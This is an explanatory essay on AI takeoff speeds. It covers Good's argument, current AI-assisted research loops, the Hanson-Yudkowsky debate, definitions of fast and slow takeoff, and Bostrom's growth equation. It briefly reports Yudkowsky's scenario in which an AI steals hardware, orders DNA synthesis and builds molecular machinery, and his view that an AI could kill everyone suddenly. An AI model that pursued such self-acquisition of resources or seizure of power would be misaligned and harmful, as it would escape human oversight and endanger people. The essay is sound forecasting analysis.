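# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and the objection that self-improvement loops are bounded

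## Where the idea of an AI takeoff comes from

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far above it. People who expect one disagree about how long it would last, with guesses ranging from hours to decades. Much of the disagreement concerns the improvement loop, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. An improvement loop strong enough to speed itself up is called an intelligence explosion. Critics object that a near-instant explosion assumes unlimited rates of improvement, and that no present system shows such rates.

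### Good's argument of 1965

The argument for an intelligence explosion is older than almost all of the technology it now concerns. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, mainly wanted to explain how the brain handles meaning, since he thought that nobody could design a very intelligent machine without knowing more about brains or thought. His passage on machines that design machines takes up only a few sentences. In steps, it runs like this:

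1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step follows almost from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If people designed the first such machine, and the machine is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including the machine itself. Two objections require only small changes to the argument. Good compared the machine with any single person, whereas large teams design real computers. Also, a machine already close to the best possible design would leave little to improve.

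The fourth step needs more than Good supplied. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the passage only implies the repetition, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. Good's steps don't specify how much better each machine is than its predecessor, or how long each takes to build. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving forever. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good's premises therefore give a sequence of improving machines, but whether it explodes depends on quantities he left open, and most of the later dispute is about those quantities.

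Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

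### The improvement loop in today's AI companies

Good's argument starts with a finished machine that beats people at everything. At AI companies today, AI already helps improve AI while people still do part of the work, so it is useful to know what that work consists of.

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A training run is the long computation that sets those numbers. Software shows the network a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its answers. The computing power this takes is called compute. Companies need compute to train models, to run finished models for customers and to test ideas for the next model, and these uses compete with one another. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think-tank at Georgetown University, says in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial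 intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026) that customer demand may slow AI-powered research for this reason.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*. It divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next.

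One turn of the loop goes roughly as follows. Someone has an idea, such as a different way of choosing the network's starting values. Researchers code it and test it on a toy model, because a full-size trial would use too much compute. Engineers combine the changes that worked, add new training data and start a full training run, which produces a new model. Safety teams check the model. The company's own staff then use it to write code and run experiments for its successor, so the next turn begins with better help than the last.

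AI systems now do a good deal of the work of AI development. Joe Spisak of the AI company Reflection AI told Hindustan Times that a leading model can increasingly take a rough idea, design an experiment, run it on a toy model and return with a plan for doing the same at scale. Such work takes people hours and the models about half an hour. People still choose most of the goals, and Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement in choosing them is well below theirs. Some of the work hardly involves computers, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. As of June 2026, no model could build its own successor without people.

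This makes the present loop, unlike Good's, a matter of degree. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from cases where people do almost everything to cases where AI does everything, including loops whose gains soon fizzle out. By that definition the loop already exists, but the existence of a loop is very weak evidence that an explosion will follow.

A turn of the loop often yields algorithmic progress, which means using better methods to get the same ability from less compute. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, for 168 hours on 32 of the best chips then available. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, recently trained Nanochat, a chatbot of about the same ability, in three hours on a single computer with eight chips. That is 24 chip-hours, down from 5,376, though some of the reduction comes from faster chips. After some months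 of further work, Karpathy cut the time to just over two hours.

In March 2026 Karpathy handed the job of cutting the model's training time to Autoresearch, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own). A week later the training time was one hour and 39 minutes, an 18% improvement on his own best. The agent had picked better starting values and increased the amount of text the model attends to, among other changes. Karpathy had missed these changes, though he found none of them particularly novel.

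The case shows an AI system doing useful research on AI training, though on a small model that is seven years out of date. It does not quite show a loop, because making Nanochat faster did not improve the agent that did the work. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for designing algorithms, comes closer. In 2025 it found better ways of multiplying matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, which sped up the training of Google's main language model, Gemini, by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it helped to train the model it depends on.

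Training a better model is only one way AI could improve AI. Ord also lists designing better chips, improving the tools for making chips, fine-tuning its own weights (the model's adjustable numbers) and rewriting its harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. These methods differ greatly in speed, since a new harness needs no training run while a new chip requires manufacturing. None is instantaneous, and Ord notes that many could take months or years per cycle of improvement.

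### Vinge and the 2008 debate

Good had given his argument a deadline but had not said how fast the change would happen. Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, addressed its speed. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

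Vinge expected progress to be fast by analogy with evolution. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection does. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge thought a machine that ran such experiments at far higher speed would leave people behind as radically as people had left other animals behind. Its work would include creating still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". This adds to Good's account the idea that each machine takes less time to create than the one before, as well as being better. Later mathematical models of an intelligence explosion are meant to capture this feature.

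Vinge called the event a singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He wondered what the world would look like a month or two after it, or a day or two, and conceded that he had only analogies to go on. He also gave an early description of how an improvement loop might stall. If brains turned out to need far more computing power than most of his contemporaries supposed, hardware progress might level off before the singularity, because nobody would have managed to automate the increasingly complex design work that kept it going. The result would be very powerful hardware without runaway improvement.

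A small group of enthusiasts then took up the idea. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's singularity for two weeks on the Extropians email list, with Vinge taking part. The contributors included the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would become the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff. Ten years later, the two held a debate that gave the field much of its current vocabulary, including "foom", the word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities.

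The posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), followed a conversation at a conference in Oxford. Hanson had suggested analyzing the question with production functions, the formulas economists use to relate inputs to output, and checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote that this had surprised him because it had never occurred to him that his view should yield numbers.

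Hanson opened with a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias* on 12 November 2008 about an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can more or less take over the world. He asked readers what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He also asked why the same plan would sound reasonable for a small team of AI minds if it sounds absurd for a company.

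Six days later Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on, which was more than the debate's reputation suggests. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about a scenario in which a single AI goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this a probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson relied on what economists know about growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky relied on an account of how intelligence works. Hanson asked where the sudden scenario was best presented, and complained that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of growth economics. Yudkowsky credited the idea to Good rather than to himself.

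Both men had in mind either a program written by hand or a computer emulation of a human brain. Today's systems are neither, and get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of data. Some of what each man said in 2008 therefore concerns machines that nobody has built, and each argument has to be checked to see whether it still applies to today's systems.

### From analogy to measurement

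According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, thousands of blog readers followed the exchange, and it set the terms of the debate for the early 2010s. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and the book appeared in 2013. The arguments of these years were mostly philosophical and relied heavily on analogies. Comparing an AI takeoff to the Industrial Revolution suggested it would be gradual, while comparing it to the step from chimpanzees to humans suggested it would be abrupt. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that his own method allowed little precision. He was willing to say that things should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time of some exponential should fall by half. By 2013 he had concluded that the available analogies contradicted one another and that it was necessary to reason about the process directly.

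From about 2018 the argument increasingly took the form of economic models, although there were earlier examples. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had written down equations for an AI-driven acceleration as early as 1985, and Hanson was drawing on growth economics in 2008. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual case in an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*, framing his forecast in terms of how quickly world output would double. Ord cites a run of papers, starting with one by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in 2017, that model the loop with equations in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. The newer models made the dispute easier to conduct, because people who disagree about the value of an exponent can say which data would change their minds, which is harder to do in a disagreement about chimpanzees.

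AI companies themselves began publishing some of those data in 2026. Anthropic released figures on how much of its own code Claude writes and on how much more its researchers believe they produce with Claude's help. In May 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the evidence on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and partly because METR's earlier research had found that people rarely give calibrated answers to such surveys.

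## What "fast", "slow" and "discontinuous" mean

People can only say which data would change their minds if they agree on what they are forecasting, and in the takeoff debate they often didn't. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, complained that people would argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff and then, when he asked what they meant, describe something quite different from what he had assumed. He collected about a dozen definitions, which mix up four questions:

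- How much time passes between human-level AI and AI far above it?
- Does AI ability jump well above what its earlier trend would predict?
- Does one project leave the rest of the world behind?
- Does growth speed up at all?

Answering one of these questions tells us very little about the others. Hanson, for example, defended the "slow" side in 2008 but also argued that AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months.

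### Elapsed time

The best-known definitions by the clock come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's clock starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability. It stops at strong superintelligence, which he defines as a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists his three bands:

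- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

Bostrom based the bands on how much people could do in the time. In a slow takeoff, governments could react, and engineers could test each slightly stronger system before building the next. In a fast one, people could rely only on preparations they had already made. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, based on an argument that weighs the effort put into improving a system against the difficulty of improving it. The bands do not depend on when the takeoff begins, so someone could expect human-level AI in 2100 and superintelligence the next day.

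It's hard to say when this clock should start. Today's leading models run small experiments faster than people do but choose goals less well, and such a system may never become "human-level" overall on any particular day. The researcher Tobias Baumann raised this objection to definitions that rely on such thresholds. Barnett reports that Baumann preferred to ask how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a large share of economic activity. He also allowed "quickly" to be measured relative to the pace of economic or social change instead of in calendar time.

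*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, which came out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, goes further and proposes a measure to replace calendar time. The measure is how much useful work people can do on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose better tools make every computer scientist a hundred times as effective. A one-month takeoff would then allow as much work as about eight years would today. This is closer than calendar time to what people worried about AI care about, but it's harder to measure and a poor basis for a forecast. As a reader of the proposal replied, nobody knows how effective researchers will become or how much work alignment will need.

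### World output

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it.

Christiano's slow takeoff starts with the world economy doubling in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year. That is roughly six times the rate of an economy that grows at 3% a year and needs about 23 years to double. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that Christiano compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

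A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can still fall within Bostrom's "moderate" band. Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months, with each doubling continuing to take half as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they take less than eight years in total.

A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can be fast by Bostrom's, because the two definitions measure different periods. For example, AI systems somewhat below human level might double world output between 2030 and 2034, and then in 2035 one system might reach human level and become strongly superintelligent two days later.

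Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for growth that was fast by Christiano's definition, meaning a doubling with no earlier doubling in four times as many years or fewer. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no sign of a doubling in the 24,000 years before. The farming case is uncertain because records for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such event in about five thousand years, while his slow takeoff would follow the same overall pattern as growth since then.

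Christiano's two categories differ less than their names suggest. The LessWrong forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and yet remain a small part of the economy until just before it takes over most of it. A reply, apparently from Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which AI can substitute perfectly for people and total output is human output plus AI output.

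Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total rose from about 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so this takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 50 to 200. The total rose by only about half over the four years before that, so this takeoff is fast.

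The difference between tripling and quadrupling is enough to change the label, though the two worlds would feel much the same to live in. The reply put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40 to 50%, up from an earlier 30%. Almost all of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary, and really abrupt changes got less than 10%. So a high probability of "fast" on Christiano's test is weak evidence that someone expects a sudden event.

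### Yudkowsky's objection to measuring output

Christiano had described the opposing view as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. In a long written exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky denied that this was his view (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". There is never a year of 3,000% growth, because an AI kills everyone before its effects could show up in economic growth.

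Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect ordinary growth right up to that point. Regulation and slow adoption account for much of what limits the economy, and better technology doesn't remove either. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely shorten the time it takes to get vaccines to people. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, since most of them aren't about language. An AI that could build houses would still need permission. In his view, world output tends to return to its trend after almost any shock, until some AI can act without anyone's approval.

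He was happy to argue on Christiano's terms if an AI consuming the whole solar system within a few days counted as a one-year doubling of output. In that case, he thought, there would clearly be no four-year doubling beforehand. So his view does fit Christiano's test as a forecast, but he objects that output is a bad measure of what AI systems can do. He seems right about this, because output also depends on what people have adopted, and a company can keep a very capable system to itself.

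Christiano's test still helps tell the two forecasts apart, though mainly by offering a way to refute Yudkowsky's. If AI doubles world output over four years and humanity survives, Yudkowsky was wrong about the run-up. If growth stays ordinary, both men can keep their views, since Christiano can say that the doubling has yet to start. The test would clearly favour Yudkowsky only after a takeoff that, on his account, would leave no one alive to check the result.

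### Breaks from the earlier trend

"Discontinuous" has a reasonably exact definition, which Barnett quotes from Katja Grace's work on technological progress. A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead people to expect. Grace measures the size of a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. If the best score on some test has risen by 5 points a year and a new system adds 50 points at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Barnett defined a continuous takeoff as the opposite, with powerful AI developing roughly as someone extrapolating from the past would have expected.

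Whether a development counts as continuous depends heavily on what one measures. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contained only a small amount of new technique, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played. It therefore looks continuous if one measures technique but not if one measures playing strength. He had similar cases in mind when he wrote that every development is continuous on some level if one looks hard enough for that level.

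Whether a change counts as discontinuous also depends on which trend one extends. Hanson sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. Someone in 1800 who extended the previous century's growth would have badly underestimated growth in the next century. By that standard the Industrial Revolution was a break from the trend, even though it took many decades. But someone who extended the whole series of growth modes might have expected it. Grace acknowledges that her definition leaves the choice of trend to judgement.

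Some readers objected to Barnett's word "continuous" because a mathematical curve can be continuous and still almost vertical. They preferred "gradual" or "incremental", but those words also suggest something about elapsed time, and it is useful to have one word that doesn't. CeSIA judges continuity by how predictable progress is. A takeoff with ever-shorter doubling times is continuous if people could have projected the pattern of shortening, and one that lasts decades is discontinuous if it proceeds by unexpected jumps. Usage of the other terms still varies, and CeSIA's chapter uses "slow" for a takeoff over months or years, which Bostrom called moderate.

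### Whether one project pulls ahead, and whether growth speeds up

Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether a single project would leave everyone else behind. Hanson claimed that progress would be fairly even across projects, because he thought of AI as an input to the whole economy, rather like electricity. His side gets called slow, though he did not deny that an economy running on AI would grow much faster than today's.

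Eric Drexler holds one of the positions between the two. He expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, and pointed out that technology already helps to improve technology. He sees self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help. AI could therefore help to improve AI without any one system getting far ahead of the others.

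*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a wiki about AI forecasting, compares several of these positions in a table. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, so "slow" in Christiano's sense does not mean that the improvement loop stalls. They disagree about whether AI will change the world a great deal before the explosion and whether one project will get far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo is listed as expecting both. The table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which conflates a jump above the trend with a lead over rivals. If five companies made the same breakthrough in the same week, AI ability would jump but none of them would gain a lead over the others.

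Barnett uses "no takeoff" to mean that the world economy never grows at a very high rate, perhaps more than 30% in a year, after AI is developed. Superintelligent computers might still exist without transforming the economy, so there could still be a takeoff in Bostrom's sense, from human-level AI to superintelligence.

### Proposals to drop the word "slow"

Christiano knew that the label "slow takeoff" sounded odd. He wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, and sooner. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. He argued that weak AI may change the world sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later too. So, counting from 2021, when he was writing, they expected large impacts later than he did.

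Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, asked people to stop using the word "slow" for smooth takeoffs. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff would take more calendar time, and expected policymakers to make the same mistake. A smooth takeoff might be quicker than a sharp one, because AI would help build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers would get little such help until near the end. Raemon suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had too many syllables to catch on.

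Whether smooth takeoffs arrive sooner is a separate empirical question, and Raemon believed only weakly that they do. AI already does a good deal of the work of AI development, which fits a smooth takeoff so far, but a jump could still come later. One weakness of the proposed words is that "smooth" describes the shape of a curve but not its length, so anyone who cares how many months people will have to react needs to give that number too.

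### Four invented takeoffs

The definitions are easier to compare on cases in which every relevant fact is known.

In the first case, a new training method raises AI overnight to about human level, a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress. AI ability then stays at that level permanently. Rivals copy the method within months, and world output grows by 5% a year as businesses adopt it.

In the second, several companies' systems advance together from human level to strong superintelligence over eighteen months, following a curve that forecasters had projected. World output grows at 3% a year before that period and doubles during its last twelve months.

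In the third, the same climb takes ten years. Growth in world output has gradually risen to 20% a year by the start of the climb, and it stays at that rate throughout.

In the fourth, one company's system goes from human level to strong superintelligence over a weekend, a jump far above any trend. The company tells nobody, and world output keeps growing at 3% a year.

| Invented case | Bostrom's clock | Jump above the trend in ability? | One project far ahead? | Christiano's output test |
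|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then plateau | Starts but never stops | Yes | For a few months | Neither doubling happens |
| Smooth rise over eighteen months | Moderate | No | No | Fast |
| Decade of steady growth | Between moderate and slow | No | No | Four-year doubling, but never a one-year doubling |
| Hidden jump in one company | Fast | Yes | Yes | No result while growth stays ordinary |

In the decade of steady growth, the world economy becomes about six times as large, but this still counts as "no takeoff" in Barnett's sense because growth never passes 30%. The hidden jump is close to what Yudkowsky fears, and a person who watched only economic statistics would miss it. In the plateau, ability jumps once and then stops rising, which shows that a discontinuity need not lead to a takeoff.

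The eighteen-month rise is continuous, and no project pulls ahead. Bostrom would have called it moderate, but it is fast by Christiano's test. If weaker AI had already doubled world output over the four years before, the same rise would have been slow by that test. A takeoff can therefore be continuous and still very quick, so smooth AI progress so far does not show that there will be plenty of time. Continuity does help in one way, because safety measures that work on weaker systems are more likely to carry over to the next ones. But in this case people would have only eighteen months to test them.

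## The argument for a fast takeoff, premise by premise

People who expect a takeoff of hours, weeks or months usually rely on four claims about the improvement loop:

1. AI systems will be able to do AI research about as well as the people who do it now.
2. Better systems will be better at AI research, by enough that the gains don't shrink from one round to the next.
3. Each round will take much less time than people now need to produce a new generation of AI.
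4. Nothing outside the loop, such as a shortage of compute, will hold it back.

Good started from the first claim and left the other three open. Later authors tried to support those three, and some also argued that a sudden jump would happen even without a self-improvement loop.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed Good's argument in a 2010 paper and in a 2012 reply to his critics. In the reply, he named as the key issue a "proportionality thesis", which holds that, within a suitable class of systems, a designer that is more intelligent by some amount δ can produce systems that are also more intelligent by δ. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Chalmers's statement of the thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

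Suppose δ is a percentage, and let D(x) be the intelligence of the best system that a system of intelligence x can design. By the thesis, raising x by 20% also raises D(x) by 20%. If that holds for every percentage, then D(x) = cx for some constant c. When c is 0.9, every system designs something less intelligent than itself, so the loop produces no improvement. When c is 1.2, every system designs one that is 20% more intelligent, and after 38 rounds the latest is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. The argument therefore also requires that some system can design one more intelligent than itself. Proportionality then sustains the improvement as long as the systems stay within Chalmers's class.

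This rules out the sequence that Good's premises allowed, in which the gain halves each time and the total gain never passes 21%. But the thesis doesn't specify how long a round takes. Thirty-eight rounds take 38 days if each lasts a day, and 38 years if each lasts a year. The thesis also requires a scale on which "a thousand times as intelligent" means something. IQ can't provide one, because an IQ score records how someone ranks among other people. Recent models of takeoff avoid the problem by using another measure, such as how much compute a given ability requires.

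### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky treated proportionality as an open question about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system invests in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. It can then do more thinking, and it uses some of that thinking to make the next improvement.

He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction fades if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that appear late, when fission products break down. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would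 have doubled every tenth of a second.

The same gain per round can therefore produce growth about 1,200 times faster when the rounds are shorter. Yudkowsky added that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The example separates the gain per round from the length of a round, and a fast takeoff needs a large enough gain and short enough rounds.

He then described three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets back about 6.91 units. If it adds those to its effort, it gets back about 6.91 again. In that world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one would.

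In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the work in an economy that already grows exponentially, and growth speeds up until the economy's doubling time is between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the description.

In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. The first AI to get lasting returns rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to vastly more hardware, without having to wait for a new chip factory. By the time these quick gains run out, it is clever enough to solve problems such as how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors.

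The scenario depends on the quick gains taking the AI to the stage where it can make its own hardware, but it includes no estimate of how far they would take it. Protein folding was only an example, but it turned out to be a poor sign of how advanced the AI would be by then. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, and it could do nothing to improve itself.

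### Brain size and human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k could be well above 1 came from human evolution. If intelligence had steeply diminishing returns, each step towards modern humans should have taken far more natural selection than the step before. He pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Each step took very roughly two million years. He called this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

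Brain size supports a similar inference. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and brain tissue uses a great deal of energy. Natural selection would have stopped favouring larger brains once the benefits no longer outweighed the extra energy use. Since our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, the benefits of further growth must have continued to outweigh the energy it required.

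Yudkowsky also thought human history understates what an AI could do. People invented farming, science and computers, and each invention helped with the next. But nobody could use these inventions to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or improve how those neurons process information. An AI could do all of this to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours. In 2008 he made the same point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Human engineers had kept that growth exponential, and he thought it would be very odd if it stayed only exponential once the improving computers were doing the research.

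This evidence counts against the fizzle, at least over the range from apes to humans. It is much weaker evidence about the range above humans, which no animal has entered. Natural selection also favors traits that lead to more offspring, and the ability to design a better mind didn't help early humans have more. Christiano's reply centered on a related argument, that evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities that let people build technology.

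### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known equation in this debate. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom called the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance". With I for intelligence, O for effort and R for resistance:

dI/dt = O / R

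At first people supply nearly all the effort, so O does not depend much on I. If O and R both stay constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. Bostrom described a later crossover, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, we can reasonably simplify by assuming that effort grows in proportion to intelligence, so O = aI, where a is a constant.

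Suppose first that resistance is constant at R₀. The equation becomes dI/dt = (a/R₀)I, and its solution is exponential growth:

I(t) = I₀ e^(at/R₀)

Every doubling of the system's intelligence takes the same time. If the first takes a year, ten take ten years and make the system about a thousand times as intelligent.

Now suppose that resistance falls as intelligence rises, halving each time intelligence doubles, so that R = R₀I₀/I. The right-hand side then contains I squared, and the solution is:

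I(t) = I₀ / (1 − at/R₀)

The denominator of this fraction reaches zero when t = R₀/a, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite. Growth that reaches infinity in finite time is called singular. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the tenth takes about 17 hours, and intelligence becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

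In a third case, resistance doubles each time intelligence doubles. The extra effort and resistance cancel out, so intelligence again rises in a straight line, even though the system does all the work.

The equation alone doesn't determine which case applies, because any growth curve fits it with a suitable choice of R. The argument therefore rests entirely on Bostrom's claims about effort and resistance. The equation also doesn't fix the length of the first doubling, which depends on a and R₀. The falling-resistance case lasts two weeks if the first doubling takes a week, and twenty years if it takes a decade.

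### Whether a soft takeoff needs fine tuning

Yudkowsky had claimed more generally in 2008 that when a system's improvements feed back into the thing doing the improving, the process should either peter out quickly or go "foom". He considered a soft takeoff unlikely because it would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns".

To examine the claim with Bostrom's equation, let effort grow in proportion to intelligence I, as before, and let resistance vary as I^p for some number p. Each doubling of intelligence then takes 2^p times as long as the previous one. If p is negative, the doublings get shorter and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If p is positive, they get longer and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Growth is steadily exponential only if p = 0, and there is no obvious reason for p to be exactly zero.

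The mathematics is right, but it only separates the outcomes cleanly if growth can continue without limit. Over a finite range, small values of p make little difference. If the first doubling lasts a year, ten doublings take about fourteen years when p is 0.1 and about seven and a half when p is −0.1. Neither looks like a fizzle or an explosion, so the range of values that would give a soft takeoff is fairly wide.

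Yudkowsky's claim also assumes that the loop runs only on its own gains, but AI companies now add more chips every year. If effort also rises with a chip supply that grows by a fixed percentage a year, the same equation settles into steady exponential growth for any positive p, without fine tuning. His argument applies best to a loop that has become much stronger than its outside inputs. In that situation, a fast takeoff needs p to be clearly negative, and whether it would be is an empirical question.

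### Jumps that need no improvement loop

Chalmers's proportionality, Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment and Bostrom's falling resistance after the crossover matter only if AI is improving AI. Two other arguments for a sudden jump do not depend on this.

One premise is that general intelligence may have a threshold. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, though their abilities are far more limited than ours. He took this as weak evidence that adding the last necessary part can make a mind much more powerful. People went from stone tools to spacecraft without redesigning their own brains, so recursive self-improvement did not cause this jump. Bostrom described a similar case for AI, in which programmers have everything except one key insight, and the system that includes it might go from well below human level to well above it without stopping in between.

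The comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence for a large effect than for a sudden one. *Homo sapiens* had existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone invented writing, and most of the difference in what the two species can do has built up since then. To support a fast takeoff, the comparison needs the further assumption that an AI would learn much faster than a culture does.

The other argument is that many of the resources an AI could use may exist before the software is good enough to use them. Bostrom called this an overhang. If software is the last part of human-level AI to arrive, there may already be enough computers to run huge numbers of copies of the AI on the first day. He thought there could be a data overhang too, since an AI that had just learned to read well could work through a library of human knowledge very quickly.

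The reserve of data looks much smaller now, because developers already train their models on enormous amounts of internet text. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the supply of such text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

OpenAI already appears to have enough hardware to run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that the company can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day is the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared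 with the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ.

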